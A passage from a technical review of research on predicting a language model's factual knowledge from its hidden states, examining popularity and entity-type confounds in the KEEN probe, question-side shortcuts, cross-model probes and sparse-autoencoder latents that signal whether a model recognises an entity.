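This comparison understates how well popularity predicts accuracy. A few entities get a large share of all page views, and Pearson correlation measures only how closely a relationship fits a straight line. Suppose four entities have 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 views, and the model's accuracy on them is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Popularity predicts accuracy perfectly here, since each tenfold increase in views adds 0.2. Accuracy has a correlation of 1 with the logarithm of views, but 0.82 with the raw number.

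In a large sample the loss can be much greater. If the logarithm of page views follows a bell curve, and accuracy depends on that logarithm plus noise, the loss depends only on how widely the views are spread. Pythia 12B's correlation of 0.28 with raw page views would then imply a correlation of 0.39 with the logarithm if one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three in views. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of five, the implied correlation is 0.61, almost as high as the probe's 0.64.

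Gottesman and Geva also tested a logarithmic version of page views with a threshold. They report that their probe, KEEN, still did better in every setting, but for Vicuna 13B's biographies the gap nearly closed, with 0.65 for popularity and 0.66 for the probe. Raw page views had reached only 0.37 there, so changing the scale removed most of the probe's apparent advantage. This test covered only about 40 people, so the near-tie is imprecise. The paper does not give the logarithmic figures for question accuracy, so the size of the probe's lead there is unknown.

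The popularity baseline has two further handicaps. First, the probe learns its weights from measured accuracies, whereas popularity enters as a single fixed number. A fairer baseline would use the training entities to fit a curve relating popularity to accuracy, perhaps with separate curves for films, people and places. Second, some of the views counted came after GPT-2's release in 2019, so an entity that became famous in 2022 would count as popular even though the model could not have read about its rise.

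### What remains once popularity is held fixed

Comparing 0.28 with 0.64 leaves out how closely the probe's scores follow popularity, so it can't show how much of the probe's success comes from popularity. A partial correlation takes this into account. To compute it, one uses a straight line to predict the probe's score from page views, does the same for the model's accuracy, and correlates the errors of the two predictions. The result measures whether entities with higher probe scores than expected from their page views also tend to have higher accuracy than expected.

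With p for the probe's score, a for accuracy and v for page views, the formula is

partial r = (r_pa − r_pv × r_av) / √((1 − r_pv²)(1 − r_av²))

For Pythia 12B, r_pa is 0.64 and r_av is 0.28. Gottesman and Geva report neither r_pv, the correlation between the probe's scores and page views, nor any partial correlation, so we have to assume a value for r_pv. If it is 0.40, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.40 × 0.28 = 0.528 and the denominator is √(0.84 × 0.922) = 0.88. Holding popularity fixed then lowers the probe's correlation with accuracy only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60.

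A stronger measure of popularity changes the result. The rows below keep the probe's correlation with accuracy at 0.64 and vary the other two numbers.

| Measure of popularity | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with the probe (assumed) | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw page views | 0.28 (reported) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm, low estimate | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Logarithm, high estimate | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
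| Logarithm, close overlap with the probe | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the probe explains only about 8% (0.29 squared) of the variance in accuracy that popularity leaves unexplained, so it would mostly, but not entirely, measure popularity. For the partial correlation to reach zero, r_pv × r_av would have to equal 0.64. Since r_pv cannot exceed 1, popularity would have to predict accuracy at least as well as the probe does. Gottesman and Geva report that neither version of page views does. Popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views, therefore cannot fully explain KEEN's results on questions.

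The probe could still add information on Vicuna's biographies, where it predicts about as well as popularity does. If its scores correlated with log-popularity at 0.5, their partial correlation with the outcome, controlling for popularity, would be 0.51, and a prediction that used both would reach 0.76. If they correlated at 0.9, the partial correlation would be 0.23 and the combined prediction would reach only 0.67, hardly better than popularity alone. The actual correlation between the probe's scores and log-popularity is missing, but anyone with the original scores could compute it in minutes.

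### Page views and mentions in the training text

All of this concerns page views, which are only a proxy for what the model has read. According to *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024), PopQA uses page views, the question set EntityQuestions uses counts of Wikipedia links, and WitQA counts how often the entity and the relation occur together. WitQA's count is closer to what a model must have read to answer a question, because the training text may mention a musician thousands of times in connection with albums but never mention the musician's mother.

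Page views are an imperfect measure of a model's exposure to an entity. The partial correlation removes only the part of exposure that they capture, which makes the probe look more independent of popularity than it is. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives some idea of the mismatch by comparing page views with the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of an entity's name, a sign of how familiar the name is. The rank correlation averages 0.70 over 22 models and ranges from 0.51 to 0.85. Log-probability is itself a rough measure, since a name made of ordinary words will look familiar whether or not its bearer is famous.

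To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose the logarithm of page views correlates at 0.7 with true exposure and otherwise contains only irrelevant noise. Dividing the table's low estimates of its correlations with accuracy (0.40) and the probe (0.50) by 0.7 raises them to 0.57 and 0.71. The partial correlation between the probe and accuracy then drops from 0.55 to about 0.40. The probe would still predict accuracy beyond what exposure explains, but considerably less strongly.

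How well page views work as a proxy depends heavily on the kind of entity. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models an open-ended question about each of 4,685 people, tools, companies and other entities. A separate model judged the replies, counting an entity as recognized only if the reply contained a specific, correct fact that the answering model couldn't have guessed from the question. The entity's score, called NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that recognized it. Invented people and tools scored about 0.01, so a clearly higher score is unlikely to come from lucky guesses.

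Page views correlated with recognition at 0.83 for actors and 0.86 for athletes, but at 0.48 for AI models, 0.20 for open-source software, 0.11 for computer science faculty and 0.05 for lesser-known researchers. Li and Shi could not match two thirds of the entities to a Wikipedia article, so those entities had no page views. They say page views reflect current curiosity, while recognition depends on text that has accumulated over time. They give the example of tuixue.online, a site that tracked US visa appointments and had a peak audience of nearly a million people. Only 39% of the models recognized it, fewer than recognized some programming tools with far smaller audiences. They suggest that its users passed on what the site did without writing down its name.

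Li and Shi found a related pattern in 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. Recognition rose from 0.61 for the 10% of events with the fewest page views in their first year to 0.95 for the 10% with the most. The height of the peak in attention explained 34% of the variance in recognition, and how long the attention lasted explained less than 5 percentage points more. Their explanation is that people write most of the documents about an event while interest is at its peak, and later readers add little text. If so, a total over more than two decades, like the one in KEEN's baseline, obscures the height of the peak, which is the part of attention that matters most.

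The films and other creative works that make up much of KEEN's data may resemble actors more than researchers. If so, page views are a reasonable measure for them, and the comparison with the probe is reasonably informative. Li and Shi's results give much less reason to trust such a comparison for scientists or software. Those results are also the best argument for using a probe, because it can score the many entities without a Wikipedia page from hidden states.

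### Can one read frequency from the model itself?

If KEEN measures only how often an entity appears in the training data, the model's internal states must carry information about that frequency. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They investigated why the linear maps described earlier recover the answer for some relations but not others.

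They used GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training text is public, and counted how often the two entities in each fact occur together in it. They scored each map by whether it could edit the model's answers, for example by changing the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model gives "guitar" instead of "trumpet". In the OLMo models, a relation's score correlated at 0.82 with how often its pairs occur together and at 0.66 with how often its subjects occur overall. Maps worked nearly perfectly once the average pair occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B.

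Merullo and colleagues then tried the reverse, predicting frequency from the model. They trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on how well the linear maps worked and how confidently the model answered. On relations left out of training, it estimated how often the answer appears in the training text to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. The model's confidence and accuracy alone were of little use for predicting this. A predictor fitted on OLMo-7B also worked on GPT-J, where its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average.

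Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the predictor estimated 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry. Its predictions of how often a subject and its answer occur together were barely better than guessing the average.

So the model contains information about frequency, and some of it does not appear in the model's confidence. But this falls well short of showing that KEEN uses that information. Merullo and colleagues needed linear maps fitted to several examples of each relation, and they predicted the frequency of the answer, whereas KEEN sees only the hidden state at the end of the subject's name. The log-probabilities of names are a more direct hint. A model computes them from its hidden states as it reads the name, so those states must contain something related to popularity, and KEEN's training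 would favor using it.

Merullo and colleagues also found that accuracy doesn't always follow frequency. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples, even though a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training text. An estimate based only on frequency would underrate the model's knowledge of stars.

Li and Shi found that models' own statements about what they know behave much more like a measure of popularity than the estimate does. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of entities and asked each model which of the two it knew more about. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.53 to 0.61 with recognition across all 36 models. Among the entities a model did know, its ranking was almost unrelated to the quality of its own answers, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.04. Yet the three models'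 rankings agreed with each other at 0.90 or more.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on one graded answer per entity, and Li and Shi warn that these grades are not comparable across entities. The agreement between the models doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that a model's impression of what it knows can come largely from general fame. The same check would be easy to run on KEEN. If probes trained on different models rank entities almost identically, even where the models' accuracies differ, the probes are probably measuring fame.

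### Comparing entities with equal exposure

The most direct way to remove the effect of popularity is to compare entities that the training text mentions equally often. *LUMOS* comes close, because all its rare entities appear exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of the questions about them correctly, where guessing among four choices would give 25%. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew the answer to about 38% of these questions, since 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.54. Because the count is the same for all these entities, it can't predict which questions the model will get right. Some of the variation may come from the questions, since some are easier to guess than others.

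*LUMOS* concludes from its probes that models encode rare facts but fail to express them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe gave correct answers an average score of 0.84 for rare entities and 0.82 for frequent ones. These averages are poor evidence of encoded knowledge because they leave out wrong answers. A probe that gave every answer 0.84, right or wrong, would produce the same average for rare entities.

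Another classifier in the same study is more informative because it has to choose among the four answers. It reads the hidden state for each answer, and its highest-scoring choice was right for 91% of frequent entities and 76% of rare ones. The gap due to exposure was 15 points in the hidden states, compared with 33 in the model's own answers. These accuracies may overstate what the hidden states contain, because the method can sometimes succeed by using the plausibility of the choices. On questions about events after the models' training, for example, it picked the right answer 53% of the time in one set and 35% in another. These classifiers also check proposed answers, which is a different task from KEEN's.

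Researchers could settle whether KEEN measures more than popularity by training it on a model with public training text, such as OLMo 2, and counting how often that text mentions each test entity, including by its alternative names. They would then group entities with similar counts and correlate the probe's scores with accuracy inside each group. If the correlation fell to near zero, the probe would be measuring how often the model saw the entity in training. Each group should also contain only one kind of entity, because the probe might otherwise succeed by distinguishing between kinds, such as films and footballers.

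Such a test would need more questions per entity than KEEN's data provide. Matching entities on exposure removes some of the real differences in their accuracy but none of the luck in measuring it. In the earlier estimates for Pythia 12B, real differences between entities account for a variance of 0.059 and luck for 0.031, at 5.5 questions per entity. If exposure correlates with measured accuracy at 0.57, as in the illustration above, matching on it leaves a real variance of about 0.030. Even a perfect probe could reach a correlation of only about 0.70 with measured accuracy within a matched group. With 20 questions per entity, the limit rises to about 0.88, which would make a weak result much easier to interpret.

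## Could the probe succeed by recognising the kind of entity or question?

Matching entities on popularity leaves a probe another way to score well, which is to recognize what kind of thing a name refers to. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about football clubs correctly on average, but only 20% of questions about minor composers. A probe that detects nothing except whether a name belongs to a club or a composer can give every club a score of 0.6 and every composer a score of 0.2. If the test set has equal numbers of each, both averages lie 0.2 from the overall average of 0.4. If accuracy within each kind has a standard deviation of 0.24, the scores correlate with accuracy at

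√(0.2² / (0.2² + 0.24²)) ≈ 0.64

KEEN's correlation for LLaMA 2 7B is also 0.64. Yet a probe that gives every club the same score could not tell a club the model knows well from one it has barely seen. KEEN's most influential tokens, such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie", suggest that KEEN may be recognising the kind of entity.

### Question-side and model-side information

The most detailed version of this objection concerns probes that read whole questions. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) divide the information in a hidden state into two parts. Question-side information is the same for every model, such as the question's topic or whether it calls for a yes or a no. Model-side information is specific to the model, such as whether it has learned the fact. They argue that only the use of model-side information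 counts as awareness of one's own knowledge, and that earlier studies counted both.

They describe three main shortcuts that let a probe succeed using question-side information. One comes from incomplete answer lists. In the ParaRel dataset, "physics" is the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn to predict failure whenever a question is about someone's field of work.

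A probe can also take a shortcut by relying on the question's topic. If a model does badly on history in general but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln, such a probe will wrongly predict failure on questions about him. Question type is a similar shortcut, because guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. On the Mintaka dataset, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions and 40% of questions with a numerical answer.

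### How AQE works

Seo and colleagues suspect that there are too many shortcuts to list, so they estimate the combined effect. They compute their measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), in three steps.

They first ask LLaMA-3-8B the questions and record which ones it gets right. They then train a small three-layer network to predict these results from LLaMA's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. Finally, they train a second network of the same design to predict the same results from a different input, the vector that sBERT produces for the question. sBERT is a model with 22.7 million parameters that summarizes the meaning of a text as a vector. It is good enough to recognize topics and question types, but Seo and colleagues assume that it is too small to know many facts, and that the few it knows are unrelated to what LLaMA knows. The AUROC of the sBERT probe is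 the AQE, and the model-side part is what remains:

model-side part ≈ AUROC from LLaMA's states − AUROC from sBERT

They also made stricter versions of the datasets. Some leave out question types that are easy to exploit, and others test the probes only on topics absent from training.

| Dataset | sBERT (AQE) | LLaMA's states | Gap | Gap / (1 − AQE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 35% |
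| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 30% |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 35% |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 40% |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 31% |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 | 32% |
| Mintaka, the same with new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 29% |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 50% |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 17% |

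The gaps are recalculated from the scores and rounded after subtraction, because some of the paper's printed gaps, such as 0.085 for Mintaka, don't match the scores. The paper also gives two AQEs for HotpotQA, 0.701 and 0.684. The lower one is probably a copying error, because it matches the figure for another dataset, HaluEval.

On ParaRel, a probe that doesn't use LLaMA's hidden states reaches an AUROC of 0.826, so the 0.888 reached by a probe that does use them is much less impressive than it looks. This is good evidence that AUROC alone isn't enough to judge such a probe.

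Seo and colleagues also observe that the gap tends to grow once the shortcuts are removed, and conclude that the probe then makes more use of model-side information. A simpler explanation is that AUROC can't exceed 1, so a baseline of 0.826 leaves little room for improvement. The last column divides the gap by the room that the baseline leaves. By this measure, LLaMA's states add about as much before the shortcuts are removed as they do afterwards on ParaRel, HotpotQA and Mintaka, with every value between 29% and 40%.

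They also tested a simpler predictor, which tells the model to answer in one word and averages the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the original ParaRel, it scored 0.692 and the probe scored 0.888. On new topics, it beat the probe by 0.731 to 0.703, and on the strictest version of Mintaka by 0.755 to 0.728. A single number can carry little information about the topic, so this predictor can't learn many shortcuts and its score depends less on them.

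### Does subtraction isolate what the model knows?

The subtraction can greatly understate how predictive model-side information is on its own, because AUROCs don't add. Suppose question-side information alone gives an AUROC of 0.80, and so does model-side information alone. If the two signals are independent and normally distributed, using both gives about 0.88. The subtraction then attributes 0.08 to model-side information, even though that information alone scores 0.30 above chance. The gap measures what model-side information adds to a probe that already has the question-side information.

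The two parts also overlap. "This question is about a football club" is question-side information, while "this model does well on football clubs" is a fact about the model. The sBERT probe learns the second from its training labels, which are LLaMA's own results, so it does use information about LLaMA. AQE attributes all of this to the question. Whether that is right depends on the purpose. Knowing that the model is weak on composers helps a developer decide when to look up a source, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell which composers it knows.

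The subtraction also errs in the opposite direction. sBERT may fail to recognize that an unusual name belongs to a Hungarian composer, while a larger model would recognize this even with no other information about him. His occupation and nationality are question-side information by the definition above, but AQE misses them, so the subtraction counts them as model-side. A small text model therefore gives at best a lower limit on what one can predict from the question.

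### From questions to entities

KEEN's input is an entity's name without a question, so it can't detect that a question calls for a yes or a no. It could still benefit indirectly from question types, because the questions Gottesman and Geva asked about an entity depend on what kind of entity it is. One template asks what color the entity is and applies to 1,044 entities, about as many as have a composer (1,041) or a producer (1,163). These are probably films, for which Wikidata records whether they are in color or black and white. A model that answers "red" for *Iron Man 3* gets no credit, and if it does this with every film, all films score lower for a reason unrelated to how well the model knows them. The apparently faulty template for place of death would likewise lower the scores of dead people as a group.

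Incomplete answer lists should matter less, since Gottesman and Geva accept alternative names and allow for questions with several answers. Averaging over several questions also reduces the effect of any one bad question, but it doesn't remove an error that affects every entity of the same kind. The topic shortcut still applies fully, because the probe could rely on the kind of entity instead of the topic.

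The Explain dataset comes closest to KEEN's task. Every prompt asks the model to explain a named entity, such as Simone Biles or the Battle of Gettysburg, so only the name varies, and the probe predicts whether the explanation will be correct. Using LLaMA's hidden states achieves half of the possible improvement over sBERT, more than on any other dataset. This is encouraging for probes like KEEN, but the probe lost most of its advantage over sBERT when the entities came from new topics. Part of what it had learned must have been specific to the kinds of entity in its training data, such as finer distinctions among films or musicians that sBERT misses but a larger text model might detect.

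### Predicting knowledge without running the model

Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried such larger text models in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*. Their method, PEEK (Proxy Embeddings to Estimate Knowledge), takes facts from two databases, DBpedia and YAGO, and writes each one as a sentence, such as "Kerala is the birth place of Sathaar". They ask the target model either whether the sentence is true or whether it is false, chosen at random, and count the fact as known if the model answers correctly. A text-embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and a linear layer trained on 80% of the facts predicts which of the others the target model knows. PEEK uses only the target model's answers, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-4o.

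On DBpedia, the best of six embedding models reached an AUROC of 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 for GPT-4o. On YAGO, the best scores were 0.83 and 0.65.

Sharma and colleagues emphasize accuracies of around 90%, but these figures are doubtful. Three of the embedding models have exactly the same accuracy for GPT-4o-mini on DBpedia, 90.42%, although their AUROCs range from 0.72 to 0.82. Most likely, all three predicted the more common label for every fact, in which case 90.42% is the share of facts with that label. The best embedding model's 91.09% would then be less than one percentage point better than always guessing the more common label. However, Sharma and colleagues report that label's share as 66.67%, perhaps from a different set of facts.

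They also compared PEEK with a probe on hidden states, but they used the states of Llama-3.1-8B for every target model, so PEEK was compared with a model's own states only when Llama-3.1-8B was the target. In that case, the best of six embedding models on each database scored 0.81 against 0.61 for the hidden states on DBpedia, and 0.69 against 0.59 on YAGO. The other five embedding models scored between 0.51 and 0.67 on DBpedia. The samples were also small, at about 0.1% of each database. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model's own states are always the best predictor of what it knows.

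PEEK failed completely on Llama-3.3-70B, where the embeddings scored about 0.5. Sharma and colleagues compare the task to predicting the output of a random number generator, but a probe on Llama hidden states reached 0.67 on the same DBpedia facts, so the labels can't have been entirely random. They are still a rough measure of knowledge, because all the statements are true and a model that always says yes gets credit whenever the question asks whether the statement is true.

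PEEK's better results imply that one can predict a good deal of what a model knows without looking inside it, but not that the kind of entity is all that matters. The two most successful embedding models are built on Mistral 7B, a language model that has itself learned many facts, and PEEK gives them the whole fact as input, including the answer. These models may be detecting that a fact is widely known, or even that it is true. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the embedding models' training data may have included text generated by GPT models. PEEK picks up whatever language models have in common, which includes a large amount of shared knowledge.

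### Reading another model's hidden states

If models share so much, a natural control is to predict one model's accuracy from another model's hidden states. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this for individual questions in *Masked by Consensus*, using Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states at the end of the question to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, and another on Gemma's hidden states to predict the same thing.

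A model's own states gave little or no advantage on the full test sets. In a version of the experiment that also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, using a model's own states instead of the best alternative changed AUROC on trivia questions by 0.018 for Gemma, 0.000 for Llama and −0.010 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this was because the models agree so often. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma knows the answer will usually be right about Llama too. They tested the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the trivia questions, each model's own states now did better, by 0.034 for Gemma, 0.018 for Llama and 0.015 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Across the factual datasets in the main experiment, the advantage was about 5% of the improvement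 still possible over the best alternative, and there was no advantage on mathematics problems.

Even this small advantage may be overstated. If Gemma's states contain information about what Gemma knows, that information is wrong about Llama on every question where the two models disagree. Gemma's states would then predict Llama's answers poorly on these questions even if Llama's states contained nothing specific to Llama. But a gap can appear only if at least one model's states contain information about its own knowledge that goes beyond the question. The result is therefore better evidence that model-specific information exists than of how much there is.

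Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, then trained probes on the target model's hidden states for that sentence. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the advantage over guessing that probes trained on the full questions had. This suggests that much of the signal that question-level probes use comes from the entities.

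They also found that the advantage of a model's own states is absent in the early layers, appears roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way up, and then grows. KEEN's correlation is already substantial in the first three layers and rises in later ones. If the same pattern holds for entities, most of the early correlation comes from information any model could extract from the name, and anything specific to the model is more likely to contribute to the later rise.

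### Which controls did KEEN run?

The most direct control is to compute the correlation separately for films, footballers, cities and so on. Probes that only recognize the kind of entity would score near zero within each group. Gottesman and Geva report no such breakdown for questions, and the result could be anywhere in a wide range. For Pythia 12B, the probe explains 41% of the variance in accuracy. If the kind of entity explains a share k of that variance, and the probe captures all of it, the average correlation within kinds is

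√((0.41 − k) / (1 − k))

This gives 0.51 if k is 20%, 0.40 if it is 30%, and zero if it is 41%.

Probes trained on questions still worked in their biography test. The test comes close to this control because it includes only people, but the probes could still be relying on finer categories. Gottesman and Geva also trained a model further on texts about particular entities, and found that those entities' scores rose along with accuracy. The training doesn't change what kind of entity each one is, so the kind of entity can't explain the rise.

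The KEEN paper did not try to predict one model's accuracy from another model's hidden states, or from text embeddings. Either control would show how much of the correlation depends on the particular model. The first would have been easy, since the paper used six models and a common set of entities. For example, one could train a probe on LLaMA 2 7B's states to predict Pythia 12B's accuracy. If its correlation also reached 0.64, KEEN would be measuring how well language models in general know an entity.

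Gottesman and Geva do not report results with shuffled labels, another standard control. In this control, researchers assign the measured accuracies to the training entities at random, retrain the probe, and test it on the real accuracies of new entities. The correlation should be close to zero, typically within about 0.04 for 694 test entities. A clearly higher value would suggest a leak between the training and test data. This check is less necessary for KEEN than for many probes, because no entity appears in both sets.

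Shuffling the accuracies among all entities can't show whether the probe relies on the kind of entity, because it also removes the difference in accuracy between kinds, such as clubs and composers. Shuffling them only among entities of the same kind would keep that difference and remove everything else. A probe retrained on those labels could learn only the kind, so its correlation on the test entities would show how much of KEEN's 0.64 correlation a probe can reach by recognising the kind alone.

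## Does the model itself use a signal of whether it knows an entity?

Even a probe that passed every control for popularity and kind of entity would show only that a hidden state contains information about what the model knows, not that any later layer uses it. Testing whether the model uses a signal requires changing the signal and seeing whether the answers change. The effect also has to be compared with that of same-sized changes in other directions, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter what a model writes.

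Ferrando and colleagues searched the two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B for internal signals of whether the model recognizes an entity. They then strengthened or removed these signals and counted how often the model declined to answer.

### Latents for known and unknown names

They found the signals with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

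x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the hidden state, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is a number for how strongly that direction is present. A direction together with its activation is a latent. Training minimizes

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active latents)

The second term penalizes every active latent, so most activations are zero for any given input, and many latents respond to one recognizable thing. Ferrando and colleagues used a public collection of autoencoders that covers every layer of Gemma 2.

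Labels come in only when one chooses among the latents. Ferrando and colleagues took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each latent, they then compared how often it was active at the last entity token:

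unknown separation score = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

The known separation score reverses the subtraction. A latent that is active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones has an unknown separation score of 0.75. Used as an on-off classifier, it has an AUROC of (1 + 0.75)/2 ≈ 0.88.

They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by the lowest of its four scores. This ranking addresses the worry that a probe might only recognize the kind of entity, because a latent that merely detected films would score near zero within films and so rank near the bottom. They also dropped latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

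In Gemma 2 2B, the latent that best indicates an unknown entity is active on Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men", while the latent that best indicates a known entity is active on LeBron James, Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*. Separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The latents that separate known from unknown entities across all four kinds of entity are also concentrated in the middle layers, below the three layers KEEN uses.

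The labels make this separation look cleaner than it would be on an ordinary list of names, which would include entities the model partly knows. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar dataset and found that for 1,865 of 3,669 entities, roughly half, Gemma 2 2B knew some facts but not others. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of clearly unknown entities and 10% of clearly known ones, for a score of 0.8. If half of all entities fall in between, and the latent is active on 60% of the less-known ones in that group and 40% of the better-known ones, its score over the whole list falls to 0.5.

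The threshold for "known" is also low. A film has up to six facts in the dataset and can count as known even when the model gets four of them wrong. The latents therefore separate entities the model knows something about from those it seems to know nothing about. KEEN has the harder task of distinguishing an accuracy of 0.4 from one of 0.7.

### Familiar names or familiar words?

As a check, Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows the share of titles that activated each model's best latents.

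| Best latent for | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entities | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known entities | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the latents are far from perfect detectors. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither latent. In the 9B model, more than a fifth of them activated the known-entity latent, perhaps because many song titles are common phrases or repeat older titles.

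The latents might track how predictable the tokens of a name are, rather than whether the model knows the entity. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent's activation on general web text with the probability the model had assigned to the current token. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent. They call such correlations negligible.

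The figure of 0.067 is less reassuring than it seems. The known-entity latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a signal that is almost always off can't correlate strongly with anything that varies from token to token. For a signal that is simply on or off,

r = (difference in means / standard deviation) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which it is on. With p = 0.006, the square root is 0.077, so a correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a difference of about 0.87 standard deviations. Tokens that activate the known-entity latent may therefore be a good deal more predictable than average. The case is better for the unknown-entity latent, although Ferrando and colleagues note that its tokens, too, have somewhat lower probabilities than usual.

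### Making a model refuse

Gemma 2 comes as a base model, which only continues text, and as a chat model, which Google trained further to follow instructions and to decline some questions it can't answer. The autoencoders come from the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents in the chat model. They steered it by adding a latent's direction to the hidden state:

new x = x + αd

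They did this at the last entity token and at the tokens that mark the end of the instruction, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent in the 2B model raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for all four kinds of entity. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when this latent was strengthened.

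The push was about twice the length of the hidden state, with α between 400 and 550. Because it was so large, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the steering with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Their sample replies show why this baseline is necessary. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, and at 500, within the range used for the main test, it replied only that the question seemed to be about a professional soccer player. At 800 it changed his name to Leo Barnhart.

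A second intervention avoids this problem, because it removes the signal and adds nothing. For every matrix W whose output is added to the hidden state, Ferrando and colleagues subtracted the part that lies along the unknown-entity direction (a row vector of length 1):

new W = W − Wdᵀd

After this change, no component can write in that direction, and the 2B chat model refused far less often. This is better evidence than the steering results that the model normally uses the signal, because removing a direction that played no part in refusals should not affect them. The result also suggests that chat training reused a signal the base model already had.

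The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already refused most questions about unknown entities, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on known ones. Refusals rose when they strengthened the unknown-entity latent and fell when they removed its direction, but did not fall when they strengthened the known-entity latent.

They also asked the Gemma models directly whether they were sure they knew an entity, and measured how strongly each favored "Yes" over "No". Strengthening the unknown-entity latent weakened the preference for "Yes" on known entities, and strengthening the known-entity latent slightly increased it on unknown ones. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B favored "Yes" even for unknown entities, so the signal had only a limited influence on this answer.

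*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) later made the latents a core part of a method for getting a model to forget chosen information.

### How recognition could affect recall

Ferrando and colleagues identified two of the upper-layer attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that carry facts from the entity to the answer's position. When the entity is the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the head in layer 18 extracts tokens such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the one in layer 20 extracts "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones.

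How much a head attends to a token depends on how a vector from the current position compares with a vector from that token, called its key. If the unknown-entity latent changes the entity's key, the heads will attend to the entity less and extract less from it. Steering experiments support this, since strengthening the unknown-entity latent reduced attention even to known entities, and strengthening the known-entity latent increased it.

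These experiments used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, much lower than in the refusal tests. They compared each recognition latent with ten random latents over 100 prompts. The table shows how many times out of ten the recognition latent changed attention significantly more than the random latent in the predicted direction.

| Model | Known-entity latent | Unknown-entity latent |
|---|---|---|
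| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is the unknown-entity latent in the 9B model, where the second-best latent passed nine of the ten comparisons. The effect on attention is therefore reasonably well established, but the latent that best separates known from unknown entities is not always the one that produces it.

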